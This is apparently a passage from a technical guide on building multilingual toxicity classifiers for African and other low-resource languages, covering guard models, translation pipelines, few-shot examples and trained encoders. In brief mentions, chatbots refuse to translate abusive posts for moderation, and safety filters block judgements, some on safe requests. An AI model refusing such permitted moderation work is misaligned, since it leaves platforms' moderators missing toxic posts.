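For most models, the language of the conversation mattered more than the language of the policy. DeepSeek-3.1 lost 15 points when only the conversation's language changed, and another 2.5 when the policy's language changed too. Developers can choose the language of the policy, but the conversation's language causes the larger loss, and they can change that only by translating the conversation.

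With everything in the African language, gpt-oss-120b and six of the eight guard models had F1 scores no better than about 67. A model that flagged every conversation would get about the same score if about half of the conversations break their policy, as the design implies. F1 here must count only the violations, since macro F1 could hardly fall as low as NeMoGuard's score of 1.4.

General-purpose models mostly beat guard models, as they did in AfriGuard. Abdullahi and colleagues also say that larger models lose less performance in African languages, but gpt-oss-120b scored below gpt-oss-20b in all three conditions. They suggest that heavy safety training made the 120-billion-parameter safeguard model less flexible outside English. That can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary gpt-oss-120b also lost 16 points when the policy's language changed. Counting unreadable answers would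 show whether these models misjudged the conversations or failed to answer in the required form.

### Do English policies work better?

Ten of the 15 models can take a policy from the prompt, and eight of those did worse when the policy was in the African language than when it was in English. The exceptions were DynaGuard and Qwen-3.1 8B. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard also improved, but their developers trained them on fixed policies, so their gains are weak evidence of how well they follow a new one. UbuntuGuard's African-language policies are machine translations of its English ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with the effect of translation errors and can't by itself show that instructions should be in English.

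The translations in the test data contained many errors. Abdullahi and colleagues had a GPT-based program score each translation out of 100, then dropped every policy-conversation pair in which either one scored below 70.

| Language | Average score, conversations | Average score, policies | Pairs before filtering | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 97.9 | 94.7 | 313 | 313 |
| Ewe | 96.9 | 95.3 | 345 | 345 |
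| Swahili | 97.0 | 93.3 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | 96.4 | 82.9 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | 95.3 | 69.7 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | 93.3 | 66.4 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | 94.5 | 62.1 | 166 | 74 |
| Yoruba | 92.4 | 54.3 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 93.0 | 48.6 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 92.4 | 42.6 | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0.4 | 0.0 | 261 | 0 |

Filtering removed the translations with the worst scores, but the scores are doubtful. Akan, which includes Twi, got 94.7 for its policies and Hausa got 66.4, although Hausa has about 25 times as much text as Twi in MADLAD-400. It seems more likely that the scoring program missed errors because it handles Akan poorly than that Google Translate is better at Akan. One native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo checked 20 pairs to set the threshold of 70, but nobody did this for the other languages. The models' high error rate in Ewe (41% with an English policy)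 could therefore be partly due to poor Ewe translations in the test.

Filtering also left some languages with very little data. The selected models misclassified an average of 44% of the Nyanja items when the whole prompt was in Nyanja, but there were only 39 of them, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Swahili, Ewe, Zulu and Akan account for 61% of the test items, so the overall F1 scores mostly reflect those four languages.

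Dey and colleagues offer some evidence that a better translation might not have changed the result. They compared instructions written by native speakers with instructions translated from English by Google, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4's macro F1 in Urdu was 64.8 with the native instructions and 66.7 with the translated ones, and in Bangla the two were equal. But Gemini Pro's macro F1 in Urdu rose from 46.1 with the native instructions to 56.5 with the translated ones, so the version of the instructions can make a large difference for some models. The instructions were only a sentence or two long. A translator could make many more mistakes in a policy of eight rules, with conditions, exceptions and the names of local institutions.

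Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* provides a cleaner comparison. It tested policies for chatbots that advise asylum seekers. The team wrote the same policy in English and Farsi, and one member is fluent in both. Three chatbots answered 30 questions in each language, and three automatic judges scored the 180 answers under each version of the policy. A perfect judge would give each answer the same score under both versions.

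| Judge | Scale | Answers whose score shifted by two or more points, or whose label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 1 to 5 | 0% to 3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Pass or fail | 10% to 21% |
| Glider | 0 to 4 | 36% to 53% |

FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, which makes its consistency less impressive. Glider's scores were closer to the human evaluator's with the English policy in five of six comparisons (the write-up reports all six, but its table shows an exception). GPT-5-nano's total number of failed answers, however, was closer to the human's with the Farsi policy. It failed 20 answers under that policy and 29 under the English one, while the human failed seven. Some of GPT-5-nano's label changes between policies may be random. The team ran it three times but didn't report how often its label changed when the policy stayed the same.

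Farsi also has far more text on the web than Hausa or Twi, and only one person provided the human scores. Still, the experiment shows that the language of a policy can change many labels even when a fluent speaker has checked that both versions mean the same thing.

UbuntuGuard is a good reason to leave a policy in English rather than put it through Google Translate. It isn't evidence against policies that Hausa speakers write in Hausa, because the study didn't test any. A sensible starting point is an English policy that quotes local insults and borderline phrases in the original language. An English policy also costs less, because a long policy in an African language takes more tokens and the program sends it again with every post.

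### Translating the text first

Bell and colleagues made the widest comparison of translated and untranslated toxic posts. They covered 17 languages, using real posts with human labels, and mostly tested trained classifiers. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic post higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows ten of the languages. "Off-the-shelf" classifiers were trained on other data, while those "trained on similar posts" used posts from the same collection as the test.

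| Language | Off-the-shelf, original text | English classifier, translated text | Trained on similar posts, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
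| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Translation beat off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and classifiers trained on similar posts in three of seven. Each score is the best that any combination achieved on the test posts, and translation had more combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when Bell and colleagues held the classifier constant.

The results for languages with less text are much weaker. In Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, every score is below 0.5, about what random guessing would achieve, with or without translation. A score of 0.38 on 5,170 Malayalam comments means that the classifier tended to rate toxic comments as less toxic than acceptable ones, which suggests a fault in the data, such as reversed labels. Without these six languages, translation scores higher in nine of ten. But of those ten, the language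 with the least text is Thai, which has 36 million documents in FineWeb2, compared with 280,000 for Amharic. Amharic's score of 0.99 needs an explanation before anyone relies on it, because it is higher than that of any well-resourced language and came from translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

The same problem undermines the most important finding for prompted classifiers. Bell and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B label posts both directly and after translating them, and translating first worked better in six of the seven languages with the least text. Those seven are Amharic and the six with scores below chance. Llama 3.1 8B is also far behind current models, which may classify the original posts well enough without translation.

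Bell and colleagues also found that translation helped more in languages with more text and better translations. The six doubtful languages make up much of the low-text end of the first trend, but the pattern is still plausible, because a developer with little Twi text has little to train a translator on. If the pattern holds, translation helps least in languages with little text, whose speakers have the greatest need for help.

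The choice of translator also affects the labels. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated their comparison on 125 posts, translations by NLLB, an open translation model, changed 19% to 25% of the labels. Google Translate changed 12% to 15%, and the large language models' own translations changed 10% to 14%.

Self-translation removes the need for a second system, but a chatbot may refuse to translate abuse. If a program passes "I can't help with that" to an English classifier, the classifier will probably label it acceptable and the toxic post will be missed. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often in Thai and seldom in the languages with the least text. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but mainly improved toxicity scores in the better-resourced ones. Kara-Isitt and colleagues told their models not to soften or sanitise the posts, an instruction that is easy to add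 to any translation prompt.

Chan and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 Turbo for both steps, found that translating first made things worse.

| Language | F1, original | F1, translated | Recall, original | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| English-Tamil | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Recall fell in every language, which fits the examples of slurs lost in translation. In English-Tamil, precision rose from 0.28 to 0.35, so the model flagged fewer comments but was right about a larger share of them. The loss may be smaller for plain threats, because hatred of LGBTQIA+ people relies heavily on coded words and the prompt didn't tell the model to preserve insults.

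Translation did help in an experiment on Marathi, a language of western India, with models from 2024. According to Slator's *Chain-of-Translation Prompting for Low Resource Languages*, models did better at several tasks, including hate speech detection, when asked in a single prompt to translate the text and then do the task. Unlike in a two-step pipeline, the original text stays in the prompt while the model chooses a label, so a slur that the translation dropped could still influence the answer.

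Dey and colleagues translated the instructions, not the inputs, so their study doesn't show that translating the inputs first helps. Their English scores come from English texts that were not translated from Urdu, and neither of their tasks involved hate speech. Other papers still often cite the study as evidence for translating first. Ghorbanpour and colleagues give it as their reason for including a prompt that asks for translation, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe it as showing that translated inputs do better. The higher English scores that Azime and colleagues report for AfriGuard don't support translation either, since English was the original language there.

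Translation is most likely to help when the translator is good, the posts use fairly standard language and the alternative is a weak model or an off-the-shelf classifier. It is unlikely to help with slang, mixed languages and coded insults. There is hardly any evidence on whether it helps the strongest current models, so a builder has to test them with and without translation.

### A test for choosing

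The test needs about 300 native posts from the development split, including at least 100 toxic ones. Mixed-language posts and unusual spellings should appear in the sample in roughly the same proportions as on the platform.

1. Ask a native speaker to write the policy in the target language and check that the English version means the same. Machine translation would bias the comparison towards English.
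2. Label the posts under all four arrangements with the same model, policy and label words. For self-translation, use one prompt that keeps the original post in view, and tell the model not to soften insults.
3. Run the first arrangement, English instructions with the original text, a second time. The number of labels that change between the two runs shows how much of any difference could be chance.
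4. Count missed harm, over-flagging and refusals separately for each arrangement, including refusals to translate. Count them again for the mixed-language posts alone.
5. Compare each alternative with the first arrangement on the posts where their labels differ, as when choosing between templates. A split of 40 to 20 in the alternative's favour is good evidence that it is better.
6. Give a native speaker the translations of the posts that the translated arrangements got wrong. If the insult is missing from the English, a different translator may help. If the insult is there and the model still accepted the post, the fault lies in the model or the policy.

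Unless an alternative clearly performs better, English instructions with the original text are preferable because they need no translator or language detector. If translation helps with ordinary posts but loses the insults in posts that mix languages, it is also reasonable to translate only the posts that a detector confidently assigns to one language.

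## Adding labelled examples, and when to train a classifier instead

Someone who has a few hundred labelled Hausa posts can put some of them in the prompt as examples or use them all to train a classifier. Either way, the posts must come from outside the development and test splits, because testing a system on posts whose labels it has already seen overstates its performance.

### What examples add to a prompt

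At minimum, labelled examples show the model the answer format. After several examples containing "Label: ABUSIVE", a model is more likely to write exactly that than "abuse" or a sentence of explanation. Examples also clarify what a policy covers. If the definition of hate leaves it unclear whether insulting a party's voters counts, one labelled post can settle it. Examples can also introduce local vocabulary. A prompt for a Nigerian platform could include one post in which *aboki* is a greeting and another in which it is an insult.

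A few labelled examples are enough to show a format, but no prompt could hold every insult in a language. Scores should therefore keep rising with more examples if the examples help mainly by teaching vocabulary, but stop improving early if they help mainly with format.

### Five examples or twenty

Muhammad and colleagues had GPT-4o and nine open models sort AfriHate's tweets into hate, abusive and neutral, with 0, 5, 10 or 20 examples in the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for six of the ten, averaged over five templates and 15 languages. SetFit, in the last row, trains a small sentence encoder on a few labelled examples instead of using a prompt. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern is more useful than the scores.

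| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, published as F1 | 62.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o, published as accuracy | 47.4 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Aya 23 35B | 19.2 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| SetFit | 37.4 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 53.0 |

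The first five examples produced most of the improvement, 20 of 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and six of nine for GPT-4o. Much of this probably came from showing the models the expected answer format. Without examples, Gemma 2 9B averaged 21.6, about what a model would score by giving every tweet the same label. Five tweets can't have taught it Somali or Zulu, so it must already have been able to tell many of the tweets apart. SetFit gained less at first but improved by another ten points between five examples and 20, which suggests that training on extra examples helps more than adding them to the prompt.

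GPT-4o has two rows because the paper seems to have swapped its F1 and accuracy figures. The other prompted models average a higher accuracy than macro F1, as expected when some classes are much larger than others. GPT-4o's reported F1 is instead higher than its accuracy, at 75 against 49% in Yoruba without examples. If the figures were swapped, its macro F1 rose by 19 points rather than the reported nine, and its final lead over Gemma 2 27B was about seven points rather than 13.

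The swap also affects which languages seem to benefit. The table shows GPT-4o's scores with 0, 5 and 20 examples.

| Language | Published as F1 | Published as accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 52.7 → 73.2 → 75.9 | 33.9 → 61.4 → 51.7 |
| Zulu | 54.5 → 59.3 → 71.4 | 36.3 → 58.5 → 61.8 |
| Tigrinya | 45.8 → 61.1 → 59.6 | 46.0 → 57.6 → 56.9 |
| Swahili | 73.7 → 81.0 → 84.6 | 57.2 → 79.0 → 84.1 |
| Hausa | 56.9 → 55.4 → 58.3 | 45.9 → 53.2 → 56.1 |
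| Nigerian Pidgin | 65.9 → 66.3 → 65.4 | 49.7 → 55.9 → 50.3 |

Adding labelled examples raised the published F1 score by 23 points for Twi and hardly at all for Hausa. Hausa gained ten points on the other measure, though, so examples may still help there. Nigerian Pidgin changed little on either measure.

### Bias towards one label

Examples can also push a model towards one label. The model predicts the next word from everything before it, so if four of five examples are labelled ABUSIVE, it is more likely to output that label regardless of what the new post contains. The last example's label often has extra influence because it is closest to the answer.

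Something like this seems to have happened with Mistral 7B, which called nearly every Twi tweet hateful when it had no examples. With five, its accuracy rose from 14% to 70%, but its macro F1 reached only 32. A model that called every tweet abusive would get an accuracy of about 71% and a macro F1 of 28 on this test split, so the examples had apparently changed Mistral's default answer from hateful to abusive. GPT-4o's Twi results may contain a milder version of the same problem. If the columns are swapped, going from five examples to 20 raised its accuracy and lowered its macro F1, which would happen if it chose the largest class more often.

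Muhammad and colleagues don't explain how they chose, ordered or balanced the examples, or whether "five" means five in total or five per class. These details matter a lot in Twi, where 84% of the tweets are abusive, so five drawn at random would all be abusive about 42% of the time.

There are two easy checks for label bias. One is to reverse the order of the examples and count how many labels change on the development split. The other is to replace the post with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and look at the probabilities. Suppose the model then gives TOXIC 0.30 and ACCEPTABLE 0.10. It favours TOXIC three to one before it has read anything. If a real post gets 0.36 and 0.24, dividing by the baseline corrects for this:

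TOXIC: 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2

ACCEPTABLE: 0.24 / 0.10 = 2.4

The correction changes the answer from TOXIC to ACCEPTABLE. Different meaningless texts can give different baselines, so it is better to average over several. This correction needs token probabilities. If a service returns only text, a builder can instead run the prompt with the examples in two or three different orders and take the majority label, at two or three times the cost.

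### Choosing the examples

Two examples per class is a reasonable starting point, and was also the most consistent remedy for prompt sensitivity in Pecher and colleagues' English experiments. More examples are worth trying, but the program sends them with every post. If each example is a 75-token tweet, 20 examples add 1,500 tokens to each call, or 1.5 billion tokens for a million posts.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects* (Fallatah, 2025) found modest gains from even fewer examples. The study used tweets in Saudi dialects, which Arabic datasets seldom cover. On 1,600 tweets, half of them offensive, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.83 with no examples to 0.85 with one and 0.86 with three. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gained the most, from 0.75 to 0.81. On a sample that kept the collection's original share of offensive tweets, 27%, GPT-4o scored 0.84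 with no examples and with three. The study drew its examples at random and doesn't report how much a different draw would have changed the scores.

Balanced examples are the safer default because no label outnumbers another. However, a prompt in which half the examples are toxic could lead the model to flag too many posts on a platform where only 2% are toxic, so builders should check the false positive rate on a random sample of posts. If it is too high, replacing a clear-cut toxic example with a harmless post that looks toxic, such as someone quoting an insult to condemn it, may help more than adding instructions.

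Choosing examples at random is simple but yields mostly easy cases. A better set would combine a clear example of each class with posts on which annotators first disagreed and then agreed after discussion. Posts that still divide the annotators are poor examples because their labels are close to arbitrary.

Another option is retrieval, in which a program searches a pool of labelled posts for those most similar to each new post and puts them in the prompt as examples. This could help with slang, since a post containing a rare insult would bring up labelled posts with the same insult. However, the program that measures similarity between sentences may work poorly in Twi for the same reasons as the classifier. Similar posts can also mislead the model. If someone quotes a slur to object to it, the search will bring up posts that use the slur abusively, and the model may copy their label. Near-copies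 of test posts in the pool would also inflate the measured score.

If there are no labelled posts in the target language, the examples can come from another language. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes an earlier method, PARC, that retrieves similar sentences from well-resourced languages and adds them to the prompt. English examples can show the format and the policy, but not local insults. Zulu examples in a Xhosa prompt might also show some of the insults, because the two languages are closely related. The evidence for borrowing across languages is stronger for training a classifier than for prompting.

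Labelled examples in the prompt aren't enough if the model can't read the language. Ibrahim and colleagues' models labelled Amharic at about chance level, even with six examples in every prompt.

### How many labels a trained classifier needs

Training changes the model's parameters, so a classifier can learn from thousands of posts without processing them again for each new post. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, measured how a classifier's accuracy grows with the number of labels. They trained XLM-T, the multilingual encoder that Ghorbanpour and colleagues later compared with prompting, on ten random samples of each size, from 10 to 2,000 tweets. In some runs they first trained it on 20,000 English posts. The table gives macro F1 on new tweets from the same collections after training on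 20, 200 and 2,000 tweets in the target language.

| Language | Target language only | English first |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 48 → 70 → 81 | 66 → 75 → 82 |
| Portuguese | 42 → 67 → 73 | 63 → 70 → 72 |
| Italian | 40 → 70 → 78 | 63 → 73 → 77 |
| Arabic | 43 → 69 → 70 | 52 → 66 → 70 |
| Hindi | 47 → 47 → 56 | 52 → 56 → 60 |

Most of the gain came by about 200 tweets, and English data helped most below that number. Röttger and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fits the results well:

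F1 = a + b × ln(N)

For Spanish, with training on English first, the score rises by 3.63 points per unit of ln N, where N is the number of labelled tweets in the target language. Each doubling of N therefore adds 3.63 × ln 2, or about 2.5 points. Going from 1,000 tweets to 2,000 brings the same gain as going from 100 to 200, but annotators have to read ten times as many additional tweets. Across the five languages, a doubling added between 1.1 and 2.7 points.

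Hindi was the exception to these fast early gains. Only 12% of its tweets are hateful, so a random sample of 200 contains about 25 hateful ones. The encoder trained only on such a sample scored 47, the same as a classifier that never flags anything. Adding more randomly sampled tweets even made the encoder worse on HateCheck's functional tests. When it was trained on English first, its Arabic score on these tests fell from 60 with 20 Arabic tweets to 31 with 2,000, as it labelled more and more of the test cases harmless.

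It is therefore better to address the shortage of hateful examples before trying to enlarge the whole dataset. In *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) found that two simple methods were effective, showing the model the rare class more often or dropping some examples of the common one. Selecting likely abuse before annotation, as the AfriHate team did in eight languages, addresses the same problem earlier.

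Another way to get more from a small set of labels is to take a model trained for natural language inference, the skill the entailment prompt relied on, and train it on those labels to judge whether "this text is hateful" follows from the post. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) tested this in five languages in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*. This method did much better than ordinary training on the same few labels, but it outperformed models first trained on English hate speech only when the English data came from a different domain than the test data.

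Twi and Tigrinya are both scarcer on the web than any of the five languages Röttger and colleagues studied. An encoder pretrained on little text in a language would probably need more labelled examples to perform as well.

### AfriHate's encoder against GPT-4o

AfriHate provides the most direct comparison between trained classifiers and prompted models in languages with little pretraining text. Muhammad and colleagues started with AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder whose pretraining text covers all 15 AfriHate languages. They trained a separate version for each language, using about 2,500 to 4,600 tweets for most of them, and a combined version on all the languages together, using about 62,500 tweets. The separate versions averaged 76.5 and the combined version 78.2, compared with 71.7 for GPT-4o with 20 examples.

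The encoder's averages also look too high to be macro F1. In Yoruba, the published score for the separate version is 72.4, but the mean of its three class scores from another run is 57.4. When the class scores are averaged over all languages, the combined encoder still leads GPT-4o by about six points, 74.3 to 68.0. By this measure, the combined encoder beat GPT-4o in 12 of 15 languages, including by 19 points in Hausa. GPT-4o did better in Yoruba, Somali and Algerian Arabic.

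The table shows F1 on the hate class alone. These figures come from a single training run and a single template, so small differences mean little.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the collection | Encoder, own language | Encoder, all languages | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 150 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Somali | 388 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Zulu | 147 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
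| Xhosa | 210 | 66.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Hausa | 343 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 64.4 |

The encoder's F1 of 6.9 in Yoruba probably means that it found only a handful of the hundred or so hateful tweets in the test split. It had at most 50 hateful tweets to learn from. GPT-4o also did far better than the encoder on hate in Algerian Arabic (71.4 against 27.4), which has only 716 training tweets. GPT-4o can also do better on other rare classes. Twi has very few neutral tweets, and GPT-4o scored 47.6 on them, compared with 22.1 for the encoder trained on Twi alone.

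Muhammad and colleagues suggest that prompting may be better where hateful training examples are scarce. That fits Yoruba but not Zulu or Xhosa, where hateful tweets are about as rare but the encoder matched or beat GPT-4o. The kind of hate may matter as much as the amount. Nearly all of the Zulu hate targets ethnicity, perhaps often with the same few words for foreigners, while the Yoruba hate is spread over ethnicity, politics, religion and other targets. A small sample can therefore cover the Zulu hate much better than the Yoruba hate. Having few hateful examples is a warning sign, but only a test will show whether a trained classifier can detect hateful tweets.

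Training on all the languages together raised the hate score by almost 11 points in Zulu and six in Xhosa, but lowered it by eight in Hausa.

The encoder's training and test tweets come from the same collection and the same annotators, which gives it an advantage it would lose on a real platform. GPT-4o saw only 20 of those annotators' labels. It is also an old model now, and a current one might well close the six-point gap. But Koch and colleagues (2026) showed that trained classifiers remain competitive on real comments.

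### Small classifiers and borrowed data

Further pretraining on the right kind of text can improve an encoder without any new labels. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) continued the pretraining of AfroXLMR on 3.6 million unlabelled sentences from tweets and news in 14 African languages, then trained it on AfriHate. The model's average score over 14 languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8. Over a third of that gain came from Yoruba, where the score rose from 53.4 to 77.9. The new Yoruba score is hard to believe, since the same model scored only 54.8 in Yoruba after a further round of pretraining. Without Yoruba, the average gain is about three points. Twi, which had fewer than 9,000 sentences in the new corpus, gained 1.5 points, and Hausa, Somali and Swahili didn't improve.

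Belay and colleagues also report that their encoder beat GPT-4o, by 68.8 to 63.5 on a slightly different average. But they compared it only with zero-shot prompts, and AfriHate's results suggest that adding a few examples to the prompt would have removed much or all of that lead.

The 270-million-parameter classifier that Azime and colleagues trained on chatbot requests is promising mainly because it needs little compute to run. They started from AfroXLMR-base and trained one version to separate safe from unsafe requests and another to assign categories of harm. The training data combined AfriGuard in ten languages with a larger, model-written English set about situations in 40 African countries. The main comparison is with ShieldGemma 9B, which performed close to chance, so matching it would prove little. A comparison with AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, the best open model on the same requests, would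 be more informative.

Azime and colleagues also trained general-purpose models on the same kind of data. Tiny Aya Earth's score on African-language requests rose from 75.5 to 86.8, even though it was trained to answer or refuse requests, not to label them. This is a third option for builders who have tens of thousands of examples and can afford to train a larger model.

More labels don't guarantee a better classifier. In *UNITYAI-GUARD*, Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for six Indian languages on 567,651 texts and tested them on 30,000 texts that native speakers had checked. The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest of their three models.

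| Language | Training texts | mBERT | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 38,171 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| Telugu | 157,591 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| Urdu | 65,380 | 81.9 | 87.6 |
| Hindi | 72,164 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Punjabi | 34,345 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| Tamil | 200,000 | 81.8 | 78.6 |

Tamil had the most training data and some of the lowest scores, while Marathi did well with a fifth as much data. The larger model scored only about two points higher on average. Beniwal and colleagues labelled any text containing certain toxic terms as toxic, so a classifier could do well partly by learning that list. Such a classifier would probably also flag people who quote the terms.

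They also report that the models did very badly without training, with Aya Expanse scoring 19 in Tamil. But the program gave the models only the text, with no instruction or list of labels, so this result isn't evidence against prompting.

Beniwal and colleagues kept a separate classifier for each language because a word can be neutral in one and offensive in another. For instance, some North Indian surnames may look like insults to speakers of South Indian languages. Pooled training, which helped in Zulu, carries this risk.

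For CREST, Bansal and Mishra, who work for the company Repello AI, trained encoders on 13 languages to classify content in 100. They grouped languages that the underlying encoder, XLM-R, represents similarly, chose one or two from each group, and machine-translated an English safety dataset of about 30,000 examples into them. They trained on Swahili and held back Hausa, among other languages, for testing. On six translated benchmarks, the larger version of CREST averaged 83.9 in Hausa and 86.3 in English.

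The clearest evidence for borrowing training data from a related language is an experiment with Hindi, Assamese and Sindhi. An encoder trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained encoder scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi (86.1 to 85.6).

Those figures are for translated English requests, so neither the training data nor the test data contains native insults. Several of the benchmarks, including StrongReject, consist only of harmful requests, so they don't penalise over-flagging. On JBB-Behaviors, which has a harmless request for every harmful one, the smaller version scored 66.4 in Hausa, slightly below the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything. On naturally collected data, both versions scored at least 80 on an Indian set, but on Cultural Kaleidoscope the smaller version scored 69 and the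 larger one 57. XLM-R also doesn't cover Twi or Tigrinya. A borrowed classifier is a useful baseline when there are no labels, but a team should test it on native posts, as with any other classifier.

### A guide by number of labelled texts

The counts below exclude posts in the development and test splits. A team with only 300 labelled posts should use nearly all of them for testing and keep a few as examples.

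| Labelled posts to spare | What to try first | Measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero-shot prompt, with a borrowed classifier as a baseline | Transfer from Hindi nearly equals direct training, on translated text | That this carries over to native posts |
| 5 to 50 | Prompt with two to five examples per class | Most of the gain comes with the first five examples in AfriHate | That this holds for current models |
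| 50 to 200 | Few-shot prompt, plus an encoder trained on English first | English data helps most below about 200 posts, in five better-resourced languages | That the prompt will usually win |
| 200 to 2,000 | Both, on the same test posts | Trained encoders overtook small prompted models at 100 to 700 posts in three languages, but not by 2,000 in four others | That the range is similar in African languages |
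| Over about 2,500 | A trained encoder, with the prompt as a check | AfriHate's encoder beat GPT-4o in 12 of 15 languages | That it would also beat the best current models |

The number of labelled posts in the rarest class that matters is more important than the total. A builder with fewer than about 100 hateful posts to train on should still compare the prompted classifier with the trained one, however many neutral posts there are. The figure of 100 is a judgement based mostly on the contrast between Yoruba and Zulu.

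The choice can also depend on the volume of posts and how often the policy changes. A small encoder costs little per post and can run on a team's own computer, which suits a platform with millions of posts a day. But if the policy changes, someone has to relabel the training data, whereas a prompt needs only a new definition and a fresh test. Being able to update quickly could matter more than a few points of F1 during an election, when new insults appear every week.

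A prompted model can also label thousands of unlabelled posts for training an encoder. Bigoulaeva and colleagues improved their classifiers similarly, using labels from several trained models. The encoder will learn the labelling model's mistakes, so native speakers should correct a sample before training, especially posts labelled with the rarest class.

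## Finding the failures that accuracy scores hide

Refusals and providers' safety filters leave some posts without a label, most often the toxic ones. Counting these unlabeled posts carelessly can therefore overstate recall by tens of points, and the error is often larger in underrepresented languages.

### Blocked answers

Azime and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested three models for grading chatbots' replies to the AfriGuard requests. They retried each blocked judgement up to three times so that connection errors would not count. The table gives the share of judgements that stayed blocked.

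| Judge | Safe requests, English | Safe requests, African languages | Unsafe requests, English | Unsafe requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The team stopped the Claude run early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's blocking rate was seven times as high in African languages as in English, so a pilot in English would have made blocking look like a minor problem.

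The reason for this jump is unclear. Gemini judged all 823 safe items in African languages, so its filter wasn't simply blocking text in languages it handles poorly. The judges were also given the chatbots' replies, which were less safe in African languages, so Gemini may have received more harmful text. Blocked rates could be quite different for insults between people, which are less like the dangerous requests filters are built to stop. Providers also change their filters, so the blocked rate needs measuring again with every new model version.

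An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. A test set has 100 toxic and 900 acceptable Hausa posts. Of the toxic posts, the classifier flags 48, accepts 16 and returns nothing for 36. Of the acceptable posts, it flags 45, accepts 837 and returns nothing for 18.

| Treatment of blocked posts | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the test | 75% | 52% | 5.1% | 0.61 |
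| Counted as toxic | 84% | 57% | 7.0% | 0.68 |
| Counted as acceptable | 48% | 52% | 5.0% | 0.50 |

Dropping the blocked posts is the most misleading choice, because it can hide a large difference in performance between two languages. Suppose the same classifier blocks only five of 100 toxic English posts and flags 71 of the other 95. Its recall on the posts it answers is again 75%, but it has caught 71 toxic posts in English and 48 in Hausa. The dropped posts are also a biased sample, since posts that trigger a filter are probably among the worst.

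Each of the other two rules matches how some real systems work. If a blocked post goes to a human moderator, it has in effect been flagged, and if it stays up, the classifier has missed it. Reporting both recalls, here 84% and 48%, lets readers use the one that fits their own system.

Treating a block as a sign of toxicity can mislabel many acceptable posts when toxic posts are rare. It would have worked well in the AfriGuard trial, where all 402 of Gemini's blocks and 91% of Claude's blocks in African languages fell on unsafe requests, but more than half of the items in that trial were unsafe. On a platform where 2% of posts are toxic, Claude's rates from the trial would block about 14 toxic posts and 106 acceptable ones out of every 1,000 posts, so only about 12% of the blocked posts would be toxic. The real share could be higher, because AfriGuard's safe requests are about sensitive scenarios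 and ordinary posts should trigger the filter less often.

### Malformed answers

Sometimes the model answers, but in a form the program can't read. It may add a preamble, translate the label word into Hausa, give two labels or stop halfway through an explanation. For *RTP-LX*, a test of toxic text in 28 languages, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues had to write a special program to extract scores from such answers, partly because GPT-4 tended to begin with phrases such as "One possible answer is".

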